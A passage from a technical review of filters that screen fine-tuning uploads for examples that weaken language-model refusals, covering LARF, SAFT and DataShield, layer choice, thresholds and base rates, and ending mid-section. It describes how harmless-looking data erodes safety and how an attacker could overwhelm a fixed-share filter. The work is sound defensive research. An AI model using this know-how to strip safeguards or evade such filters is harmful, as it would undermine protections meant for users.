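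If the classes are not spherical, a probe with the right weights can separate them much better than a projection onto the difference of their means. With a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.8 in the two-dimensional example, the projection onto the difference of the means has $D/s=2$ and an error of 16%. Projecting onto $\Sigma^{-1}d$ instead raises the ratio to 3.3 and lowers the error to 4.8%.

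In high dimensions, a typical example can be almost as far from its own class mean as from the other. Its distance from its own mean is about $s\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and $D=4s$, that is $64s$, compared with about $64.1s$ from the other mean. The nearest-mean rule would still be right 97.7% of the time, because the random variation affects both distances almost equally and cancels when the rule compares them. The variation doesn't cancel when comparing distances to individual references. In this model, a harmful example has only about a 53% chance of being closer to a random harmful reference than to a random safe one, so the vote of a few neighbours would be poor evidence.

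The same arithmetic makes the size of the reference sets more important than it seems in two dimensions. With 100 examples per set, the chance error in the difference of the means has a typical length of

$$s\sqrt{4096\left(\tfrac1{100}+\tfrac1{100}\right)}\approx 9s,$$

more than twice the true difference of $4s$. The estimated direction is then mostly noise, and the error rate rises from 2.3% to about 21%. With 5,000 examples per set it is about 2.8%. These figures are pessimistic, since they assume that a representation varies equally in all 4,096 directions, and real representations usually vary far more in some than in others. Li and colleagues get useful rankings from 100 examples per set, which suggests either that their classes lie much further apart than $4s$ or that the variation is concentrated in fewer directions. Their matched requests also cancel some of the chance differences.

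### Fixed thresholds and fixed shares

Whatever the rule, the developer must choose the score above which to remove an example. The developer can use a fixed threshold, which removes few examples from a clean upload and many from a contaminated one. This requires scores that are comparable across uploads.

Thresholds do not carry over well between settings. Ham and colleagues found that the most accurate threshold for Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google, was 0.0245 at layer 11 and 0.184 at layer 14. The average harmful prompt at layer 11 scored only 0.084, so applying the layer-14 threshold there would probably miss most harmful prompts.

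The best threshold also varied with the harmless data. For the Llama 3 8B model that Ham and colleagues trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts, the best threshold was 0.965 when the harmless prompts were school mathematics problems, −0.92 when they were film-review sentences, and −0.99 when they were news articles. At −0.99, a filter removes everything except prompts within about 8 degrees of the opposite of the refusal direction. The range is wide partly because the training worked well. The film reviews and news articles were perfectly separable from the harmful prompts, so any threshold in the gap between the groups would have worked equally well. The mathematics problems were slightly harder to separate, and 4 of 500 scored above 0.965.

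Ham and colleagues then fine-tuned models on data filtered at thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The share of harmful responses stayed between 0.5% and 1.4%, with no steady trend, and was lowest at 0.9. They say they chose 0.9 to maximise recall, but under their rule raising the threshold cannot increase recall. The advantage of 0.9 is a few responses in 1,000 and may be due to chance.

The alternative is to rank the uploaded examples by score and remove a fixed share from the top, as Li and colleagues do when they drop 2,000 of 10,000. Only the order of the scores matters, so the developer needn't calibrate anything. But the number removed doesn't depend on how many examples are harmful. If 100 are harmful, at least 1,900 of the 2,000 removed are safe. If an attacker makes 4,000 of the 10,000 harmful, at least 2,000 harmful examples remain, which is at least a quarter of the filtered data. Removing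 a fifth of the data did little damage to performance on the tasks that Li and colleagues tested, where scores stayed within 0.7 percentage points of a random baseline. The loss could matter more to a customer with only 50 examples.

### Base rates

A formula shows how quickly precision falls as harmful examples become rarer. If a share $\pi$ of the data is harmful, and the filter has recall $R$ and removes a share $F$ of the safe examples (its false-positive rate), then

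$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose a filter with 99% recall and a 2% false positive rate screens one million examples. Under the Gaussian model, this performance requires $D/s\approx4.4$ and an AUROC of 0.999. Ham and colleagues report similar performance for their trained model on one mixture, where it caught every harmful prompt and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the mathematics problems.

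| Harmful share | Harmful examples removed | Safe examples removed | Precision | Harmful examples left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 19,980 | 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 19,800 | 33% | 100 |
| 10% | 99,000 | 18,000 | 85% | 1,000 |

When harm is rare, about 95% of the removed examples are safe. That may be tolerable, since the developer loses only 2% of the safe data. It is a larger problem if the false positives cluster in one subject, such as medicine or computer security, where the filter could remove most of what the customer wanted the model to learn. When harm is common, most of the removed examples are harmful, but more harmful examples get through. After filtering, the most contaminated upload contains as many harmful examples as the least contaminated one did before filtering.

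The best threshold therefore depends on the base rate and on the cost of each kind of mistake. If removing a safe example costs $c_S$ and keeping a harmful one costs $c_H$, the Gaussian model gives the lowest expected cost at a projected score of

$$t=\frac D2+\frac{s^2}{D}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_S}{\pi\,c_H}.$$

With $D=4s$, 0.1% harmful data and both kinds of error treated as equally bad, the threshold moves $1.7s$ beyond the midpoint. The filter then removes only about 100 in every million safe examples, but it finds 61% of the harmful ones. Keeping the threshold at the midpoint makes sense only if missing a harmful example is 999 times as bad as losing a safe one. That ratio could be reasonable for a fine-tuning provider, because a small amount of harmful data can weaken a model's refusals. In practice, nobody knows the harmful fraction $\pi$ in advance, and how bad it is to miss one harmful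 example depends on how many others the filter misses.

### Five premises

The formulas above describe how well a filter sorts examples under ideal conditions. The argument that filtering will make a trained model safer needs five premises:

1. The representation carries the distinction. At the chosen layer and token, harmful and safe examples must differ because of the harm, and a difference in source or phrasing is not enough.

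2. The classes lie far apart relative to their spread. Otherwise the filter has to miss many harmful examples or remove many safe ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSight*, report that both too little and too much separation go with less robust models, but this concerns how a model behaves in use. A wider separation can only help a filter to sort its data.

3. The references stand for the data screened. A boundary between one collection of harmful prompts and one collection of harmless ones may lie in the wrong place for a new customer's medical records or program code. *False Sense of Security* argues that probes for malicious prompts fail to generalise in this way.

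4. Each example belongs wholly to one class. Every rule in this section gives an example a single score, and the developer keeps or removes all of it. A long, useful answer with one dangerous paragraph fits neither class.

5. Resemblance to harmful references predicts harm from training. Otherwise a filter could label every text correctly and still leave in the safety-degrading examples. Li and colleagues offer some support for this premise, since training on their highest-scoring examples weakened refusals more than training on randomly chosen ones in nearly every test.

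## Which models and layers separate safe from harmful examples

The first two premises are that the model supplying the representations represents harm itself, and that it places harmful and safe examples far enough apart for a boundary to separate them. Whether both hold depends on how developers trained the model, and on the layer and token from which the filter takes its vectors.

### Base, aligned and purpose-trained models

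A base model has only been pretrained, while an aligned model has also had safety training. In the first version of their paper, Ham and colleagues compared how well the two kinds of model separate 500 harmful prompts from 500 harmless ones, apparently taken from BeaverTails and Alpaca. They scored each prompt by its cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction and chose a different threshold for each model.

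The base version of Llama 3 8B classified 82.4% of the prompts correctly, and the aligned version 94.4%. A third version, which Ham and colleagues trained specifically to separate harmful from harmless prompts, reached 99.8%. The refusal direction changed as this model trained, so they recomputed it every six batches from the latest 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts.

The 99.8% is probably optimistic, because the test prompts seem to come from the same two collections as the training prompts. Differences in source can help even a model with no safety training tell the two sets apart. Ham and colleagues observe that the base model can partly distinguish BeaverTails from mathematics problems, film reviews and news articles, and attribute this to the specialised content of those datasets.

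Safety training made less difference in Qwen2 7B, where accuracy rose only from 93.2% to 95.2%. The aligned version of Gemma 2 9B reached just 80.4%, below the base version of Llama 3. However, in a separate search for the best layer, the same paper reports 97.4% for aligned Gemma and 99.2% for aligned Qwen2, and it doesn't explain the discrepancy. Picking the best of eight layers would raise the reported accuracy slightly, but chance error with about 1,000 prompts is only around one percentage point, far too small to explain Gemma's 17-point gap. Using a different layer could explain it, since Gemma's accuracy was 81.8% at layer 8. The 80.4% is therefore weak evidence that Gemma separates the classes badly.

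### How much comes from pretraining

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. AUROC ranged from 0.907 to 0.944 on three base models that had never had safety training, and from 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned models derived from them. The researchers conclude that the separability comes from pretraining.

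An accuracy and an AUROC are not directly comparable, so this does not necessarily contradict the jump from 82.4% to 94.4% in Llama 3. The Gaussian model from the previous section can convert both into $D/s$, the distance between the class means divided by the spread within each class. The conversion is approximate because real scores may not follow bell curves with equal spread.

| Model | Reported result | Implied $D/s$ | Implied recall if 1% of safe prompts may be removed |
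|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base (Ham) | 82.4% accuracy | 1.9 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B, aligned (Ham) | 94.4% accuracy | 3.2 | 80% |
| Qwen2 7B, base (Ham) | 93.2% accuracy | 3.0 | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B, aligned (Ham) | 95.2% accuracy | 3.3 | 84% |
| Three base models (Lee) | AUROC 0.907–0.944 | 1.9–2.2 | 32–47% |
| Their aligned versions (Lee) | AUROC 0.946–0.976 | 2.3–2.8 | 48–68% |

The two papers agree about base models when their results are compared by AUROC. An accuracy of 82.4% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91, at the lower end of the range that Lee and colleagues found. The papers also agree that safety training helps, and differ mainly over how much. Even if it raises AUROC by only a few hundredths, a filter that must keep nearly all the safe data would catch noticeably more harmful prompts with the aligned model than with the base model.

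Pretraining could make harmful and safe prompts separable without the model representing harm as such. Lee and colleagues also tested a classifier that uses no language model, only the words in each prompt regardless of order. Its AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 corresponds to about 76% accuracy, compared with 82% to 87% for the probes on base models. Much of the separation may therefore reflect vocabulary. Words such as "bomb" are evidence of harm, but a filter that relies on them will misclassify some news reports and history lessons.

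### Trained probes and the difference of means

The choice of classifier may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Unlike a difference of means, such as the refusal direction, a trained probe can discount variation unrelated to harm. A probe could therefore separate safe from harmful examples in a base model even where a difference of means separates them poorly. If safety training made the distinction between these examples larger relative to other variation, it would help the difference of means more than the probe.

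The results for Llama 3 fit this explanation, but those for Qwen2 don't, because the simpler method gained only two percentage points there. The two teams also used different prompts and mostly different models. Running both classifiers on the same prompts, in a base model and its aligned version, would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

Safety training may add a representation of refusal as well as a clearer representation of harm. Ham and colleagues take the vector at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. At that point an aligned model may represent both that the request is harmful and that it is about to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides evidence that these are different directions. A base model has had no training in refusal, so the difference between its class means would mostly reflect harmfulness, while in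 an aligned model it would reflect both harmfulness and refusal.

If so, the aligned model's extra separation would partly measure which prompts it tends to refuse. This would help a filter when those prompts are harmful, but the filter would also remove harmless requests from the training data if the model refuses them because they sound alarming.

A larger model does not necessarily separate the classes better. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo et al.) reports a low separation score of 1.89 for Mistral-Small-24B, which has about three times as many parameters as the Llama model above. This score has its own scale, so it can't be converted into an accuracy or compared with the $D/s$ values in the table.

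### Searching for the layer that controls refusal

A filter's designer also has to choose a layer. Li and colleagues look for the layer whose weights most affect how often the model refuses. Their search uses prompts that a model should answer but might refuse, because a small change to the model can tip such borderline cases either way. It has five steps:

1. An uncensored language model writes instructions that combine a dangerous-sounding verb with an innocent purpose, such as killing time. After removing the ones that are actually harmful, Li and colleagues have 110 prompts.

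2. They multiply the weights of one layer by 1.1, leave the other layers alone, and run all 110 prompts. They count a response as a refusal if its first 32 tokens contain a phrase such as "I cannot" or "Sorry".

3. They multiply the original weights of the same layer by 0.9 and count the refusals again.

4. They repeat both counts with the weights multiplied by 1.2 and by 0.8.

5. They restore the layer and move on to the next one, from layer 11 to the last. They skip the earlier layers because previous work suggests that these do not yet distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

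Let $c_l^+(\alpha)$ be the number of refusals when layer $l$ is stronger by a fraction $\alpha$, and $c_l^-(\alpha)$ the number when it is weaker by the same fraction. The layer's sensitivity is

$$k_l=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c_l^+(\alpha)-c_l^-(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

Li and colleagues choose the layer with the highest $k_l$. They would not choose a layer that reduces refusals when strengthened, however large its effect, because the sign of $k_l$ matters. For a 32-layer model, the search requires generating 9,240 short responses (21 layers × 4 settings × 110 prompts). It needs no gradients or further training.

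The search picked layer 13 in both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5. Layer 13 in Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 370, which means that strengthening the layer by 10% produced 37 more refusals than weakening it by 10%, or 74 more for a 20% change. Mistral 7B v0.2 had a much lower peak sensitivity of 140, which corresponds to a difference of 14 refusals at 10% or 28 at 20%.

Li and colleagues scale four weight matrices in the attention component and three in the feed-forward network. The effects multiply where one matrix acts on the output of another, so changing each matrix by 10% or 20% can change the output by much more. Weakening every matrix by 20%, for example, cuts the output of the feed-forward network roughly in half, since $0.8^3\approx0.51$. Beyond 20%, many layers behaved erratically, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the changes were disrupting the model.

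### Whether the chosen layer is the right one to read

The search finds a layer that influences refusals, but a filter needs a layer where the two classes lie far apart, and these could be different layers. Changing a layer's weights alters the input to later layers, so a layer could strongly affect refusals even if a later one separates the classes more clearly.

Li and colleagues therefore checked their choice of layer for Llama 3 by training models. For each layer from 11 to 31, they used that layer's representations to rank the Alpaca examples, then fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 ranked most harmful to its safety. The examples chosen with layer 13 produced the highest attack success rate on all three safety tests. This is better evidence for the choice than the refusal counts, because it tests the layer on the task the filter uses it for. The choice of layer matters, as shown by both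 this result and the relatively small overlap between the examples chosen with layer 13 and those chosen with other layers.

Li and colleagues also offer a less convincing argument. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the average Alpaca example is least similar to both reference sets around the chosen layer, and the similarities rise in later layers. They interpret this as safety features growing stronger from that layer on. But the filter uses the difference between the two similarities. If both rise by the same amount, the difference stays the same and the classes are no easier to separate. Any component that all texts share in later layers would produce the same pattern.

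In models that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues replaced the activations of one layer with those of the original model. Refusals returned once the replaced layer was deep enough, at layer 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1. But when they froze all layers up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples, the model still lost almost all its refusals. The same happened in five other models. Finding a layer that could restore refusals was therefore not enough to protect them, and a layer that influences refusals may similarly not be the best one for a filter.

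### Which layers work best

Choi and colleagues computed the AUROC of SAFT's score from the representations at each layer of Llama 2, using an upload that was 30% harmful. The AUROC rose from the early layers to the middle ones, peaked around layer 15, and then fell slightly. They suggest that the first layers gradually gather information from the context, while the last layers condense it to predict the next word.

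SAFT relies on the direction in which the uploaded data varies most, so the curve doesn't fully measure how separable the classes are. A layer could score badly if the difference between the classes is clear but smaller than some other variation in the data. This may partly explain why the best AUROC was only 0.69, far below the figures for labeled probes. Another possible reason is that both classes came from BeaverTails, so the filter couldn't separate them by differences between datasets.

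Ham and colleagues tested eight layers in each of two aligned models. In Qwen2, accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 99.2% across the tested layers, so the choice among them hardly mattered. In Gemma 2, it rose from 81.8% at layer 8 to 97.4% at layer 11, then fell to 88.9% at layer 14.

Gemma also shows why the distance between the averages is a poor guide on its own. The average harmful prompt scored 0.11 higher than the average harmless one at layer 14, but only 0.09 higher at layer 11, even though layer 11 was much more accurate. Under the Gaussian model, these accuracies imply a $D/s$ of about 3.9 at layer 11 and 2.4 at layer 14. The scores at layer 14 must therefore be about twice as spread out, which outweighs the larger distance between the averages.

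The table collects the layers that these filters use. Depth is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

| Model | Layer | Depth | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 of 42 | 26% | Accuracy on labeled prompts (Ham) |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Earlier research on refusal (Ham) |
| Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 32 | 41% | Effect on refusals (Li) |
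| Llama 2 7B | About 15 of 32 | 47% | AUROC of SAFT's score (Choi) |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 16 of 32 | 50% | Effect on refusals (Li) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18 of 28 | 64% | Effect on refusals (Li) |
| Qwen2 7B | 18 of 28 | 64% | Accuracy on labeled prompts (Ham) |
| Phi-3-mini | 21 of 32 | 66% | Effect on refusals (Li) |
| Qwen2 | 25 of 28 | 89% | Effect on refusals (Li) |

The middle layers are a reasonable place to start, but the best layer varies too much between models to copy from one to another. Three teams chose similar layers for the Llama models, even though they used different methods. The choices differ most for Qwen2, with layer 18 in one paper and layer 25 in the other. Ham and colleagues searched only layers 13 to 20, so they could not have found layer 25. The two papers also used different criteria, one measuring how well a layer separates prompts and the other how strongly it affects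 refusals.

The trained probes in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* were about equally accurate at early, middle and final layers. This is not good evidence that every layer represents harm, because the prompts came from two collections, and even early layers may represent the differences in wording and format between them.

### The end of the prompt and the end of the response

Whether a filter can judge the response depends on which token its vector comes from. A vector from the end of the prompt is the same whether the response refuses or gives instructions, so changing the threshold, training a probe or enlarging the reference set won't separate them.

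This puts a limit on how accurate such a filter can be. For a request $x$, let $p(x)$ be the share of training examples with that request whose answers are harmful. The best a filter can do is to treat all of them according to the majority, so its lowest possible error rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{p(x),\,1-p(x)\}\big],$$

averaged over the examples in the upload. Suppose that 40% of an upload consists of harmful requests, and that each of these requests appears equally often with a refusal and with a harmful answer. A filter that uses the prompt alone will then misclassify at least 20% of the upload. If every harmful request has a harmful answer, as in the uploads that Ham and colleagues assume, the limit is zero and the prompt is enough.

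The accuracies reported above for base and aligned models are all for prompts. They show that a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but not whether it can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones. An aligned model's vector at the end of the prompt may well reflect the answer the model itself would give, but the training data contains the customer's answer, which may be the opposite.

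Li and colleagues avoid this limit by taking the vector after the response. Their layer search does not match this choice very well, because it measures whether a layer affects the model's decision to refuse a new prompt, while the filter uses that layer at the end of a response written by someone else. They publish no AUROC for their two reference sets. Their evidence that the chosen layer separates answers from refusals is a two-dimensional plot and the results of training on the examples the filter selects.

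Choi and colleagues take their vectors from the start of the response because they found that these separated harmful from safe examples better than vectors from the end. This is surprising, since BeaverTails labels each question together with its answer, and at the start of the response the model has seen at most the answer's first token. One possible explanation is that responses also differ in length, format and subject, and that by the end these differences dominate the direction of greatest variation, which SAFT relies on. A filter with labeled references can partly cancel these differences by matching the harmful and safe references on them, so the best token to take the vector from may depend on how the filter finds its boundary.

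## Filtering harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

Alpaca and Dolly contain little openly harmful text, yet training on either can weaken a model's refusals. A filter for such data has to find the harmless-looking answers that cause this, and the only way to confirm that it found them is to train a model. Two filters use representations to look for these answers. LARF, by Li and colleagues, scores an example by whether its representation is closer to those of answered harmful requests or refused ones. DataShield, by Zhang and colleagues, scores an example by how far the training answer lies from the model's own behaviour on the same request.

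### How LARF scores an example

LARF's two reference sets contain the same 100 harmful requests, answered in one set and refused in the other. With $r$ for a training example's vector after the response, $\bar r_A$ for the mean vector of the answered requests and $\bar r_R$ for the mean of the refused ones, the score is

$$s(r)=\cos(r,\bar r_A)-\cos(r,\bar r_R).$$

A list of party games might have similarities of 0.62 and 0.48, which gives a score of 0.14. A one-word answer to a quiz question might have 0.50 and 0.55, which gives −0.05. Both are harmless to read, but the list's higher score predicts that training on it is more likely to weaken refusals.

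### Training on the two ends of the ranking

Li and colleagues first tested the ranking by fine-tuning one copy of each model on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples of a dataset and another copy on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench.

| Model and data | Before training | 1,000 random | 1,000 highest | 1,000 lowest |
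|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 15% | 35.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 9.5% | 39.3% | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 3.5% | 51% | 85% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 6% | 11% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 6% | 36% | 86.5% | 9.5% |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 with Alpaca, they got 30% for the highest-scoring examples and 0% for the lowest, so the result does not depend on one team's code.

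Training on the lowest-scoring examples usually left the model safer than before. Qwen2.5 became slightly less safe after training on the lowest-scoring Dolly examples, although Li and colleagues say the pattern holds throughout. A rate of 0% could also reflect excessive refusals. The lowest-scoring examples are the ones most like refusals, so any refusals in Alpaca would be concentrated among them, and training on them would teach the model to refuse. Li and colleagues count how many of these examples are lists but not how many are refusals, and they did not test whether the resulting models also refuse harmless requests.

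### Rival methods and running costs

Li and colleagues ran the same test with three other ways of ranking data. Two of them use gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's weights. The running times are for ranking Alpaca with Llama 3.1 on 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs), and the last column is the number of hours multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Method | Basis of the ranking | HarmBench, top 1,000 of Alpaca | HarmBench, top 1,000 of Dolly | GPU-hours |
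|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARF | Representation at the end of the response | 39% | 85% | 0.5 |
| Bi-Anchoring | Gradient over the first 10 response tokens | 12.5% | 50.5% | 12 |
| GradSafe | Gradient for the request followed by "Sure" | 5% | 60.5% | 5.3 |
| SEAL | A separately trained ranking model | 13% | 65% | 48 |
| Random choice | None | 18.5% | 51% | 0 |

LARF takes little compute because it runs each example through the model once and needs neither gradients nor a second model. It used 18.4 GB of memory on a single processor. Across three models, two datasets and three benchmarks, it found the most damaging examples in 15 of 18 comparisons, tied in one, and did worse than GradSafe in two. GradSafe ignores the response in each example, which may explain why the examples it chose from Alpaca did less damage to Llama 3.1 than randomly chosen ones.

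Li and colleagues' results for SEAL are unreliable. Their paper lists the same 18 attack success rates for SEAL's highest-ranked examples as for its lowest-ranked ones. Even a ranking with no effect would not produce 18 matching pairs of rates, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Li and colleagues tested filtering on 10,000 examples from each of three specialised datasets: Magicoder for programming, PubMedQA for medicine and MetaMath for mathematics. From each, they removed the 2,000 highest-scoring examples, trained a model on the other 8,000, and compared it with a model trained after removing 2,000 at random. They measured safety with DirectHarm4, a set of 400 harmful requests chosen because fine-tuned models often answer them. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

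| Model | Magicoder: random → LARF | PubMedQA: random → LARF | MetaMath: random → LARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 28% → 22% | 29.25% → 28.75% | 18.75% → 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5% → 10.25% | 11% → 10.25% | 14.5% → 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.5% → 31.5% | 25.75% → 20.5% | 26.25% → 25.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Not tested | 56.5% → 55.75% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Not tested | 36.5% → 36% | Not tested |
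| Qwen2.5 72B | Not tested | 26.25% → 20.25% | Not tested |

The average improvement is 2.6 percentage points. In seven of the 12 comparisons the rate fell by 0.75 points or less, which is at most three responses out of 400. A rate near 28% on 400 requests has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so none of these small changes is convincing by itself. But LARF beat random removal in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other, so the effect is probably real, though small.

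Li and colleagues do not give the models' rates under this judge before training, so readers cannot work out from the table what share of the damage the filter prevented.

### Why removal has a smaller effect

The two experiments differ greatly in how much they change the training data. Suppose that LARF's scores follow a bell curve, and that the damage from training rises in proportion to the average score of the training set. If a share $q$ of the examples lies above the cut-off $z_q$, measured in standard deviations from the mean, then the averages above and below the cut-off are

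$$\text{above: }\frac{\varphi(z_q)}{q},\qquad \text{below: }-\frac{\varphi(z_q)}{1-q},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so the top 1,000 are the top 1.9%, and their average score is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Removing the top 20% of a dataset lowers the average of the rest by only 0.35 standard deviations, about a seventh as much.

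On DirectHarm4, training on the highest-scoring Alpaca examples instead of random ones raised the attack success rate by 17 to 27 points, depending on the model. A seventh of that increase is 2.4 to 3.9 points, and the observed average of 2.6 falls within that range. The agreement is partly luck, since the datasets and judges differ, but it shows that removing the top fifth of examples can make little difference even when the ranking works very well at its extremes.

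An ordinary upload never consists entirely of the most damaging 2% of a large dataset. An attacker could assemble such an upload, but removing a fifth of its examples would leave the other 80%, which are equally damaging.

The middle of the ranking also matters, because most of what remains after filtering comes from there. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested LARF by training a separate model on each of five bands of 1,000 examples, taken from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The attack success rates below are for the CategoricalHarmfulQA benchmark.

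| Model and data | Highest band | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 84% | 71% | 13% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 14% | 22% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 61% | 69% | 33% | 44% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 65% | 35% | 44% | 13% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 1% | 3% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 1% | 2% | 2% | 7% | 2% |

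For Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, the two highest bands usually did much more damage than the lowest, but the rate did not fall steadily from band to band in any of the six cases. With Dolly, the second band left Llama 3.1 less safe than the first did, so a filter that removed only the top fifth would keep the worst examples. The ranking was nearly useless for Llama 2.

Wang and colleagues' version of LARF used inner products instead of cosine similarities, so an example with a longer vector can get a more extreme score. For Llama 2, they used layer 11, the first layer in the search range, so an earlier layer may have been better. The results still give developers good reason to test several cut-offs before choosing how much data to remove.

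A filter also has less to find in the specialised datasets. PubMedQA answers average 54 tokens and almost never contain lists, so the highest-scoring examples may differ little from the rest.

### Harm or length

LARF gives high scores to long answers in Alpaca and in the other four datasets that Li and colleagues examined. The table shows the average response length and the number of list-style responses for Llama 3.1. The pattern is the same for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

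| Data | Tokens: highest 1,000 | Tokens: average | Tokens: lowest 1,000 | Lists in the highest 1,000 | Lists per 1,000 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 349 | 138 | 48 | 872 | 276 |
| Dolly | 269 | 75 | 19 | 201 | 80 |
| Magicoder | 479 | 361 | 231 | 629 | 259 |
| PubMedQA | 86 | 54 | 35 | 4 | 2 |
| MetaMath | 265 | 181 | 107 | 21 | 7 |

Length could explain some of the damage. The 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples contain about 349,000 response tokens, compared with 138,000 in a random 1,000 and 48,000 in the lowest-scoring 1,000, so the models trained on very different amounts of text even though they took the same number of steps. Long answers could also teach a model to write at length whatever the request.

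The kinds of harm that increased fit this explanation. After training on the highest-scoring Alpaca examples, models answered many more requests for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing. These requests mostly ask for a piece of writing. How often models answered requests about physical harm and illegal activities did not change significantly. If the examples had weakened the model's recognition of harm in general, the increase would probably have been more even across categories.

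Response length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by response length alone and trained Qwen3 8B on five length bands. They found no consistent relationship between length and attack success, although the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, produced the lowest attack success rate, 1.8%. Very short answers may be safe because they teach the model little about how to answer a request.

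Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used a gradient-based method to remove 20% of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a general fine-tuning collection. This lowered the success rate of one automated attack on a Qwen model from 47.7% to 37%. The removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in 6 of 11 major subsets, whereas LARF tends to select longer ones. A filter can therefore improve safety without removing mainly long answers. But Wang and colleagues found that gradient scores can be biased towards short answers, so this result doesn't establish how length affects safety.

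A matched control would answer the question more directly. For each of the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, a researcher would draw another of the same length and format, regardless of score, and then train Llama 3.1 on the matched set. A HarmBench rate near 39% would mean that LARF is finding length and format. A rate near the 18.5% for random examples would mean that the damage comes from something else that the score detects. A rate in between would indicate how much each contributes.

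Another control would remove length from the score itself. With $\ell_i$ for the number of response tokens in example $i$, the researcher would fit

$$s_i=\alpha+\beta\log \ell_i+\epsilon_i$$

to the whole dataset and rank the examples by $\epsilon_i$, the part of the score that length does not predict. If training on the examples with the highest $\epsilon_i$ still did more damage than training on random ones, the score would contain information beyond length. Li and colleagues ran neither control.

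Whether answer length is what weakens refusals matters even to a developer who only wants a safer model. If it is, counting words would work as well as LARF and need almost no compute. A filter that removes long answers also removes detailed explanations, which a customer may have collected on purpose. The programming, medical and mathematics tests would not reveal this loss, because they measure whether an answer is correct, not how thorough it is.

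### What a shift cancels

A position score uses only the training example. A shift score also uses the model's behaviour before training, so it can take account of what the model already does. Let $v$ be a direction from refusing to complying, and suppose that the projection of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ onto $v$ is a sum of three parts:

$$p(x,y)=a(x)+c(y)+f(y).$$

Here $a$ comes from the request, $c$ from how compliant the answer is, and $f$ from its length and format. If $y'$ is the training answer and $y$ is the answer that the model would write itself, the shift is

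$$p(x,y')-p(x,y)=\big[c(y')-c(y)\big]+\big[f(y')-f(y)\big].$$

The request's contribution cancels completely, but that of length and format cancels only if the model would have written an answer of similar length and format. So a long list gets a high score only if the model would normally have answered differently.

The invented numbers below show how this changes the treatment of the four hard examples used earlier to compare reference sets.

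| Training example | Position of the training answer | Position of the model's own answer | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in question, answered | 3 | −4 | 7 |
| Break-in question, refused | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Party games, long list | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Killing time at an airport, refused | −4 | 2 | −6 |

The break-in instructions and the party games look equally bad by position, but only the break-in instructions stand out by shift, since the model would have refused that question and would have listed the games anyway. Scoring by shift makes sense if training mainly teaches a model what it does not already do. If practising ordinary compliance also weakens refusals, the party games do some damage that a shift score would miss. The needless refusal has a large negative shift, so a developer worried about excessive refusals could look for such examples at the bottom of the ranking.

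The same comparison works for traits other than compliance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. An automated procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait and produces two contrasting groups of activations, and the persona vector is the difference between their means. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, also used them to examine training data. In their method, the model answers each training request itself. Its answer and the training answer are then projected onto the persona vector, and the difference between the two projections is the shift. A large positive shift suggests that training on the example will strengthen the trait.

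This method takes more compute than LARF because the model has to generate an answer to every request in the dataset, whereas LARF only processes the existing answers. For 10,000 requests with answers of Alpaca's average length, that means generating about 1.4 million tokens.

### How DataShield estimates the shift

DataShield applies this idea to compliance. It has four steps:

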